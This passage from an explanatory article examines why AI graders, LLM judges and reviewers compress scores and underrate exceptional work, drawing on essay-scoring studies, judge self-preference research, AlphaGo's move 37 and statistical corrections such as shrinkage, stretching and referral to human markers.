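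That is close to the measured error, but shrinkage can't be the whole explanation. With 200 questions, B would fall to 0.11 and the error to about 4 points, whereas the regression's measured error was still 11.1. The regression also bases each question's weight on weak models, and those weights may not suit strong ones. For example, if every earlier model failed a question, that question can't help explain differences in their scores, so the regression gives it zero weight and a new model gets no credit for answering it correctly.

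Zhang and colleagues report the size of the errors but not their direction, so their averages don't show whether the methods underrated the stronger models. They did find that, for almost every method except the plain average, errors tended to be larger for models whose pattern of right and wrong answers differed more from the earlier models'. *Anchor Points* (2023), an early paper on these methods, also reported worse predictions for outlier models and recommended using earlier models from several families. That advice is of limited use if the new model is better than all of them.

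AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, did better because it checks its predictions against the new model's real answers:

estimate = average on the questions asked + share of questions not asked × (predicted average on those − predicted average on the questions asked).

Suppose a new model gets 90% of the sampled questions right. The earlier models' results predict only 62% on those questions and 58% on the rest, which suggests the sample was slightly too easy. On a large benchmark, the estimate is therefore about 90 + 58 − 62 = 86%. The predictions are far too low for both sets of questions, so most of the error cancels out.

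With stronger models, AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but only by about 13% on average. Increasing the number of questions from 50 to 100 helped more. It reduced the plain average's error for these models from 4.6 to 3.1 points, lower than any method achieved with 50.

### Move 37

In a well-known case from the board game Go, experts misjudged an exceptional answer. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which players conventionally thought would give Lee too much territory below it. AlphaGo estimated a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play there. One of the two English-language commentators, himself a top professional, called the move very strange, and the other thought it was a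 mistake.

AlphaGo had learned which moves people tend to play from records of human games, and this gave each move a prior probability. The program then simulated how the game might continue. It chose which move to examine next by adding a bonus to the move's average result so far. The bonus was proportional to

prior probability × √(all simulations so far) / (1 + simulations of this move).

A move with a prior probability of 0.1 starts with a bonus 1,000 times as large as a move with 0.0001. But once AlphaGo has simulated the first move 999 times and the second not at all, the two bonuses are equal. If the unlikely move then does well, the program examines it more often, and its results come to matter more than its prior. AlphaGo valued move 37 because the positions that followed seemed likely to lead to a win, even though people would rarely have chosen it.

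AlphaGo won the game, although the win doesn't prove that the move was the best available. The commentators had much the same prior as AlphaGo but were far less able to test the move by calculating its consequences.

The prior also misled AlphaGo in that match. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game was another that the program gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo replied badly and lost. Its estimate of its chance of winning was still about 70% just after Lee's move, and the estimate fell only around move 87. Search can overcome a prior only if enough of the search goes to the unlikely move.

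### Do judges prefer answers like their own?

A language model that marks answers without a key has to rely mostly on what it already knows, so it may approve the answers that it would have given itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with nine judges and 39 other models. The models answered several thousand hard questions in their own words, and the judges marked each answer right or wrong. The same questions also existed in multiple-choice form, which allowed the researchers to measure the models' real accuracy and how closely their answers resembled each judge's:

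similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree, so two models don't count as similar merely because both are usually right.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this was because the more similar models were often more accurate, but after adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers as right for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

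Here the judge and the model share mistakes, and a judge can't easily detect a mistake that it would make itself. The same limitation could hurt a model that is more accurate than the judge, because the model's best answers would be the ones that differ from the judge's own. This problem is distinct from typicality bias, which in reward data is a preference for familiar wording.

A judge's apparent preference for its own answers may also be mostly confusion. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier experiments with an added control. They measured how often a judge preferred its own answer when it was worse than a rival's. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. If the judge preferred that answer just as often, it wasn't favouring itself.

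Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. In a test on news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. Some bias remained, however. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answers about 62% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites a finding that judges favour models from their own family even when they mark against a rubric.

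The 43% figure is worrying in itself because the judge did only slightly better than chance in those comparisons, even though the other answer was correct and the judge had no reason to favour its own work. A judge this unreliable on questions it can't solve is unlikely to recognize an unusually good answer to one of them. The judges in both experiments are old, and newer ones can solve many more of the questions, but they would face the same difficulty with questions beyond their ability.

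### Reviewers and novel research

Scientific reviewers judge work that is supposed to differ from what came before. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites one study in which language models put technical soundness ahead of novelty and another suggesting they may penalize innovative papers.

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compared reviews by GPT-5-mini with human reviews of 1,441 papers submitted to two leading machine-learning conferences. The model put more emphasis than the human reviewers on experimental rigour and implementation, and less on novelty and clarity. It rated weaker papers higher than the human reviewers did, but its ratings of stronger papers were closer to theirs.

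That pattern could come from score compression combined with general leniency. Suppose the human ratings average 5, and the model halves each paper's distance from 5 and then adds 1.5 points. A paper that people rated 3 gets 5.5 from the model, while one they rated 8 still gets 8. The stronger paper keeps its score, but its lead over the weaker one falls from 5 points to 2.5. None of this shows that the model marks papers down for being novel, because a reviewer can write little about novelty and still rate novel papers fairly.

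AI reviewers don't all lean the same way either. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, recorded how often reviewers who discussed a paper's novelty called the contribution novel. Human reviewers did so in 62% of their claims about novelty, a system called SEA in 83% and another called DeepReview in 41%. The benchmark checks each claim against earlier publications. This favours praise, because a claim that something is new gains support whenever the search finds nothing similar, while a claim that it is old needs a specific earlier paper. A high score therefore doesn't show that a reviewer can tell an important new idea from an unimportant one.

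Human reviewers are an unreliable standard for comparison. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) describes reviewers outside their specialty as prone to rejecting papers out of excess caution and to missing that a paper adds little, but it gives this as background and doesn't test it. A test of whether reviewers penalize novelty would compare papers of equal quality that differ in novelty, or follow papers for years to see which proved important. Without such a test, the evidence that human or AI reviewers penalize novel research is suggestive at best.

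### Work that a machine can check

Mathematical proofs largely avoid the problem, because an evaluator can confirm a proof is correct without first finding the result plausible. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n³ steps by the method taught in school. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the best possible value to be 2, which Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described as the goal mathematicians were approaching.

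In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier described the result that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In October, OpenAI had published a faster method that reaches this exponent, and outside researchers have since proved again that it works. The November proof added the more surprising result that no method can do better. No experiment could have established this, since failing to find a faster method doesn't show that none exists. OpenAI also wrote out the result for the exponent in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps and axioms.

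Suppose a mathematician had given a result like this a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. If a colleague who would approve 5% of false proofs reads the proof and approves it, the chance rises only to about 2%. If the proof instead passes a program that would let through one false proof in a million, the chance rises to 99.9%.

A proof checker has almost no measurement noise, so the shrinkage factor B is close to zero. If the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the estimate for the candidate who scored 80 in a group with an average of 50 would be 79.7, even if the group's true values had a standard deviation of 1, which would make a true value of 80 extremely unlikely before seeing the score.

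Errors are still possible because the formal statement a program checks may not mean what people think it means. Somebody still has to read that statement, but it is usually far shorter than the proof. The program also doesn't rely on a reference answer, which could be wrong. For example, a grader whose answer key gave the exponent as 2 would have marked 9/4 as a mistake.

Physics calculations are harder to check, but *TheoPhysEval* had specialists who could repeat their own. When nobody can do that, an evaluator can't distinguish a surprising correct answer from an ordinary mistake, because both differ from the expected answer. If most such answers are mistakes, an evaluator that rejects them all will usually be right, but it will also reject every discovery.

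Much research has no answer that anyone can check this way. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches a concrete calculation only after choosing a theory and deciding what to ask of it. In their experience, AI agents asked to propose new problems focus on details that people find uninteresting. Chandra and colleagues may well be right that the agents have poor taste, but they are judging it by what physicists already find interesting.

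## How can errors at the extremes be measured and corrected?

A grader that gave every essay the same mark could do well on several common tests of accuracy. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* compares language models with human raters on 1,000 American school essays, marked from 1 to 6. The human raters gave 85% of the essays a 2, 3 or 4, so a grader that gave every essay a 3 would be within one point of the human mark that often. Its average mark would be only 0.06 points above the human average.

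The 18 open-weight models in the comparison came within one point of the human score on 82% to 95% of essays. But the median model gave a matching extreme mark to only 3% of the 72 essays that people scored 5 or 6, and to 8% of the 79 that people scored 1.

Other overall figures can also hide problems. One model, Kimi-K2.6, gave marks that averaged only 0.01 points below the human marks, but it compressed the scale as the other models did. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, twelve AI graders had similar correlations with human marks, from 0.47 to 0.56, but the harshest and the most lenient differed by 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

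### Designing the test

A test that can find errors at the extremes has five steps.

1. Decide what counts as extreme and which cut-off the evaluator's users will apply.
2. Use a cheap first mark to pick out likely extreme cases, and add a random sample of the rest.
3. Get at least two new marks for each case from people who work independently and haven't seen the earlier scores.
4. Compare the evaluator's scores with the new marks at each level, and compare how widely they spread.
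5. Count the extreme cases that the evaluator recognizes at the cut-off and the ordinary ones that it wrongly flags.

Random sampling alone is expensive because extreme cases are rare. To estimate a detection rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² = 96

extreme cases. If 2% of cases are extreme, that means about 4,800 random ones. The 1,000 school essays included only ten with the top mark of 6, so a detection rate for those could be wrong by 31 points in either direction. Claude Fable 5.1 agreed with the human raters about as well as human raters agree with each other, but it marked only 50 essays. A sample of that size would typically include three or four essays with a 5 or 6, too few to show whether the model recognizes exceptional work.

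A tester can examine fewer cases by first picking out likely extremes. Of 10,000 candidates like those in the earlier examples, about 228 have true values above 70, and the 1,000 with the highest first scores include about 159 of them. A tester could examine those 1,000 and a random 900 of the other 9,000, which would include about 7 of the remaining 69. Each of the 900 represents ten candidates, so the tester counts each one ten times. If the evaluator recognizes 80 of the 159 and none of the 7, its detection rate is 80 out of 229 (159 plus 70), or 35%. Without the weighting, the rate would appear to be 48%. This design needs 1,900 cases instead of about 4,200 for roughly the same precision.

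The new marks are necessary because luck affected the first ones, so even a perfect evaluator would seem to underrate high scorers. The candidates who scored 80 on the first test average 65 on the second, 15 points above the group average of 50. An evaluator that kept only half of each real difference would give them an average of 57.5, which is 7.5 points above the group average. The ratio of 7.5 to 15 measures the compression.

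*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) uses a similar design for scientific peer review. It sorts papers by one human review, then compares reviews written with a language model's help to the remaining human reviews. The model-assisted reviews were slightly more generous to weak papers than the human reviews, and about as generous to medium and strong ones.

The covariance between two independent marks (a measure of how far they vary together) also estimates the variance of the true values, because the marks' errors don't rise and fall together. A single noisy test is a bad standard for spread because its scores vary more than the true values do.

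### How many essays does it take to detect bias?

In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) calculated how many essays a tester needs to show that an AI grader is too harsh or too lenient on average. They started with five essays, added five at a time, and stopped when the 95% confidence interval for the average error excluded zero. They did this for five models, two kinds of prompt and three collections of essays.

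| Collection | Median number needed | Enough in 90% of cases | Highest number needed | Bias never detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 10 | 176 | 1,460 | 0 of 20 |
| ELLIPSE | 5 | 5 | 85 | 0 of 120 |
| DREsS | 5 | 176 | 650 | 2 of 60 |

The number of essays needed to detect a bias depends mostly on its size. If errors on individual essays have a standard deviation of 0.85 points, detecting an average bias of 0.39 points takes about 18 essays, while detecting one of 0.05 points takes about 1,100. Llama 3.1 70B had average biases of these two sizes on ASAP 2.0, 0.39 with a short prompt and 0.05 with a full rubric. Kucia and colleagues needed 20 essays to detect the larger bias. To detect the smaller one, they needed 515 essays in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other.

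The smallest sample sizes are too small to be reliable. If an unbiased grader is equally likely to mark too high or too low, its first five errors will all go in the same direction about one time in 16. Five such errors are enough to rule out an average error of zero, so the grader would wrongly appear biased. Each further check adds another chance of a false result.

An average bias of zero doesn't rule out compression, because marks too low for strong essays can cancel out marks too high for weak ones. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating a grader's average error from a small sample and subtracting it. This corrects harshness but does not change the spread of marks.

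### Stretching the scores

Stretching compressed scores is cheap. For shrunken estimates, Louis worked out a method in 1984 for normal distributions, and Ghosh gave a general version in *Constrained Bayes Estimation With Applications* (1992). The method looks for the estimates with the smallest squared error among those that have the same average and variance as the evaluator expects of the true values. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) gives a simple approximation for cases like the candidates:

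estimate = average + √(1 − B) × (score − average).

Ordinary shrinkage multiplies a score's distance from the average by 1 − B, while the new formula multiplies it by the square root of 1 − B. With B at 0.5, the new formula keeps 71% of that distance instead of 50%. Candidates whose true value is 80 then get an average estimate of about 71 instead of 65. But the average squared error across the group rises from 50 to 58.6.

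One of Ghosh's aims was to identify cases above a cut-off. If an employer keeps the cut-off at 70, the stretched estimates pass 228 of 10,000 candidates, 75 of them correctly, while ordinary shrinkage correctly passes only 14. But the ordinary estimates would pass the same 228 people if the employer lowered the cut-off, so stretching adds no information about who is exceptional.

The method also matches only the average and the variance, so the distribution of estimates can have the wrong shape if true values are skewed. In 1998, Shen and Louis proposed an alternative that estimates the whole distribution and each case's rank, then assigns each case the value at its rank. Their method relies heavily on a good prior. *The Geometry of Informativeness* (2026) compares these methods by separately measuring errors in individual values, ranks and the overall distribution. This is sensible because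 a researcher studying how unequal schools are needs the right spread, while a single school has more reason to care about its own estimate.

Correcting an AI grader's scale requires human marks for comparison. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested a method that replaces each AI score with the human score at the same position in the distribution. If the grader's top 7% of essays get a 4 and people give their top 7% a 5 or 6, the grader's 4 becomes at least a 5. The method reduced the median error by 31%. The typical rank correlation with human scores stayed at 0.494 for the methods they compared, so the graders were no better at ranking the work. For methods fitted to all the data at once, using ten times as many human marks reduced the error by only 4.3%.

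*Close in Order, Off in Scale* shows how stretching scores differs from adding information. The table gives the results of using 100 human-marked essays to set the cutoff for each mark.

| Method | Essays scored 5 or 6 that it recognizes | Essays scored 1 that it recognizes | Marks wrong by two points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncorrected | 9% | 21% | 6.6% |
| Best model, new boundaries | 53% | 54% | 19.6% |
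| Three best models, new boundaries | 49% | 52% | 10.2% |
| Essay length only | 58% | 35% | 6.1% |
| Three best models and essay length | 71% | 45% | 3.2% |

New boundaries helped the best model find many more extreme essays but tripled its share of large errors. Adding essay length to the models' scores helped them find still more of the best essays and halved the large errors, because the human marks depended strongly on length and the models' marks depended on it much less. But rewarding length would cost a short, brilliant essay marks, and the paper advises against using length for decisions with serious consequences.

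Human-marked essays are most clearly worth their cost as a check on whether AI evaluators mark too harshly. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 30 to 100 of these essays were enough to eliminate most of the error that this kind of correction can remove. At a pass mark, the worst-case share of wrongful fails dropped from 56% to 10%. The correction can go out of date when models are updated, as new versions shifted scores by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Marking a fixed set of 20 essays again caught four of the five shifts.

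### Getting more evidence

A second independent test does more than stretching because it improves the ranking. The last column of the table assumes that the employer always passes the top 2.3% of candidates.

| Method | Average estimate for a true value of 80 | Average squared error | Share of candidates truly above 70 who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, raw score | 80 | 100 | 33% |
| One test, ordinary shrinkage | 65 | 50 | 33% |
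| One test, stretched | 71 | 58.6 | 33% |
| Two tests, ordinary shrinkage | 70 | 33.3 | 45% |
| Four tests, ordinary shrinkage | 74 | 20 | 58% |

Better data also improves stretched estimates. In simulations reported in *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (2026), these estimates came closer to the true distribution each time the data became more informative.

Running the same AI grader again does not provide an independent second measurement, because the grader can repeat its errors. Suppose that 80 of the 100 points of noise variance come from a misreading that the grader repeats every time it sees the same answer. Averaging an unlimited number of runs would remove only the other 20 points, and the average estimate for a true value of 80 would rise only from 65 to 66.7. *LLM Judges as Raters* likewise found that averaging repeated runs made marks more stable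 but not more accurate.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, with 100 human labels for every pair. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors).

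The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

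If nine tests of the candidates had errors this closely correlated, the average estimate for a true value of 80 would be 70.6, compared with 77 for nine independent tests. An evaluator that treated the correlated tests as independent would shrink its estimates too little and count the shared errors as ability. Better second sources include another piece of work by the same person, a human marker who hasn't seen the first mark or, for mathematics, a proof checker.

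### Rubrics and scored examples

Rewriting an AI grader's instructions is easy, but more elaborate instructions often make the grader worse. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compared five grading methods on four sets of expert-marked work. The table shows GPT-4.1's average error on two of those sets, as a percentage of the scale.

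| Method | School essays | Chatbot replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubric in one prompt | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.1% | 43.6% |
| Rubric split into weighted criteria | 13.6% | 23.5% |
| Automatically optimized prompt | 20.2% | 46.9% |

The fifth method, which marks each item on a list separately, suits technical answers but had no consistent advantage. RAND's main finding is that the plain rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to baseline graders. Those graders were weaker models using the same rubric, so the gain is evidence for better models, not clearer rubrics. The main results are also averages over all scores, so they can't show which method is best for exceptional work.

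Kucia and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they report the spread of marks. On ASAP 2.0, where each essay gets one overall mark, giving Llama 3.1 70B the full rubric instead of a short prompt raised the standard deviation of its marks from 0.72 to 0.91, closer to the human figure of 1.01. On ELLIPSE, where the model had to mark six qualities at once, the full rubric reduced the standard deviation for grammar from 0.54 to 0.37, further below the human figure of 0.69. A detailed rubric can therefore increase or reduce the spread of marks, so evaluators have to test it on the task they are using it for.

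Scored examples are more promising because they show the grader what a top mark looks like. *MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds, for each possible score, an already marked essay similar to the one being graded. One model then argues for the new essay's strengths, another points out its weaknesses, and a third decides the mark. The examples accounted for most of the improvement in calibration, while the debate mainly helped with broader qualities such as ideas.

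In *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026), graders with scored examples correctly marked 30.8% of the essays that people had scored 5, compared with 7.7% and 11.5% for two graders without examples. The sample may have been very small, since 8, 2 and 3 essays out of 26 would give these percentages. One of the systems limited an essay's overall mark when a specialist model found a serious fault. This caught weak essays, but it could also lower the mark of an excellent essay with poor punctuation.

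### Which cases should go to a person?

Human marks are too expensive for every case, so many systems refer to a person only the answers an AI grader is unsure about. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that asking the model how confident it was worked better than running it several times and measuring how often it agreed with itself. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes setting the confidence threshold to maximize the share of wrong marks referred minus the share of correct marks referred. Exceptional answers are rare, so they have little influence on a threshold chosen this way.

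A grader can also be confident that an exceptional answer is ordinary. When all the candidates' tests are equally noisy, the uncertainty left after shrinkage is 7.1 points for everyone, so a rule based on uncertainty would refer everybody or nobody. Such a rule may work better with real graders. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, reviewers rated their own confidence lower for better papers, with or without a language model's help, but a model grading alone may not show the same pattern.

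*Close in Order, Off in Scale* recommends correcting the scale first and then sending essays with extreme predicted marks to a person. Correction comes first because compressed scores rarely trigger a referral. Without it, the median model would refer about 2 of the 72 essays that people scored 5 or 6. At the corrected method's 71% detection rate, about 51 would be referred.

A school can also avoid the problem by referring a fixed share of the highest-ranked work, whatever its marks. Among the candidates, referring everyone with a shrunken estimate above 70 catches 14 of the 228 who are truly above 70, while referring the top tenth catches 159. Referring a fixed share works only if the scores are fine enough to rank people. If a quarter of the essays get a 4, nobody can tell from the scores which of them belong in the top tenth.

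Referral is also an efficient use of a second test. If an employer retests all 10,000 candidates and passes the top 2.3% on their average score, about 103 of the 228 pass. Retesting only the top 1,000, with the same pass mark, still finds about 96 with a tenth as many retests. With no second test, 75 pass. The second marker should finish before seeing the AI's score, so that the new mark is independent. The employer should also retest a few randomly chosen candidates from outside the top tenth to learn whom the rule missed.

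The right correction depends on the cause of the error, and some causes leave recognizable signs.

| Cause | Sign | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage because the evidence is noisy | Estimates for genuine outliers move outward as independent evidence accumulates | Get more independent evidence, or choose a cut-off suited to shrunken estimates |
| A group prior that is too narrow or comes from the wrong group | Errors at the extremes are larger than the noise and the true spread would predict | Estimate the prior again from suitable cases, cap the adjustment or use a heavy-tailed prior |
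| Compressed use of the scale | The ranking is good, but the spread is too narrow | Recalibrate with human marks, or provide scored examples |
| Harshness or leniency | The average error is similar at every level | Subtract the average error and check again after each model update |
| Typicality bias | Equally good work gets lower marks when its wording is unfamiliar | Compare marks for reworded versions, and add evidence that doesn't depend on wording |
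| Errors shared by several graders | The graders agree but are wrong | Use a different kind of evidence instead of more graders |
| Faulty reference answers | Strong models often disagree with the same answers | Have specialists recheck those answers |
| A threshold too high for rare cases | Extreme cases rank near the top but fall below the cut-off | Set the threshold from the costs of misses and false alarms |
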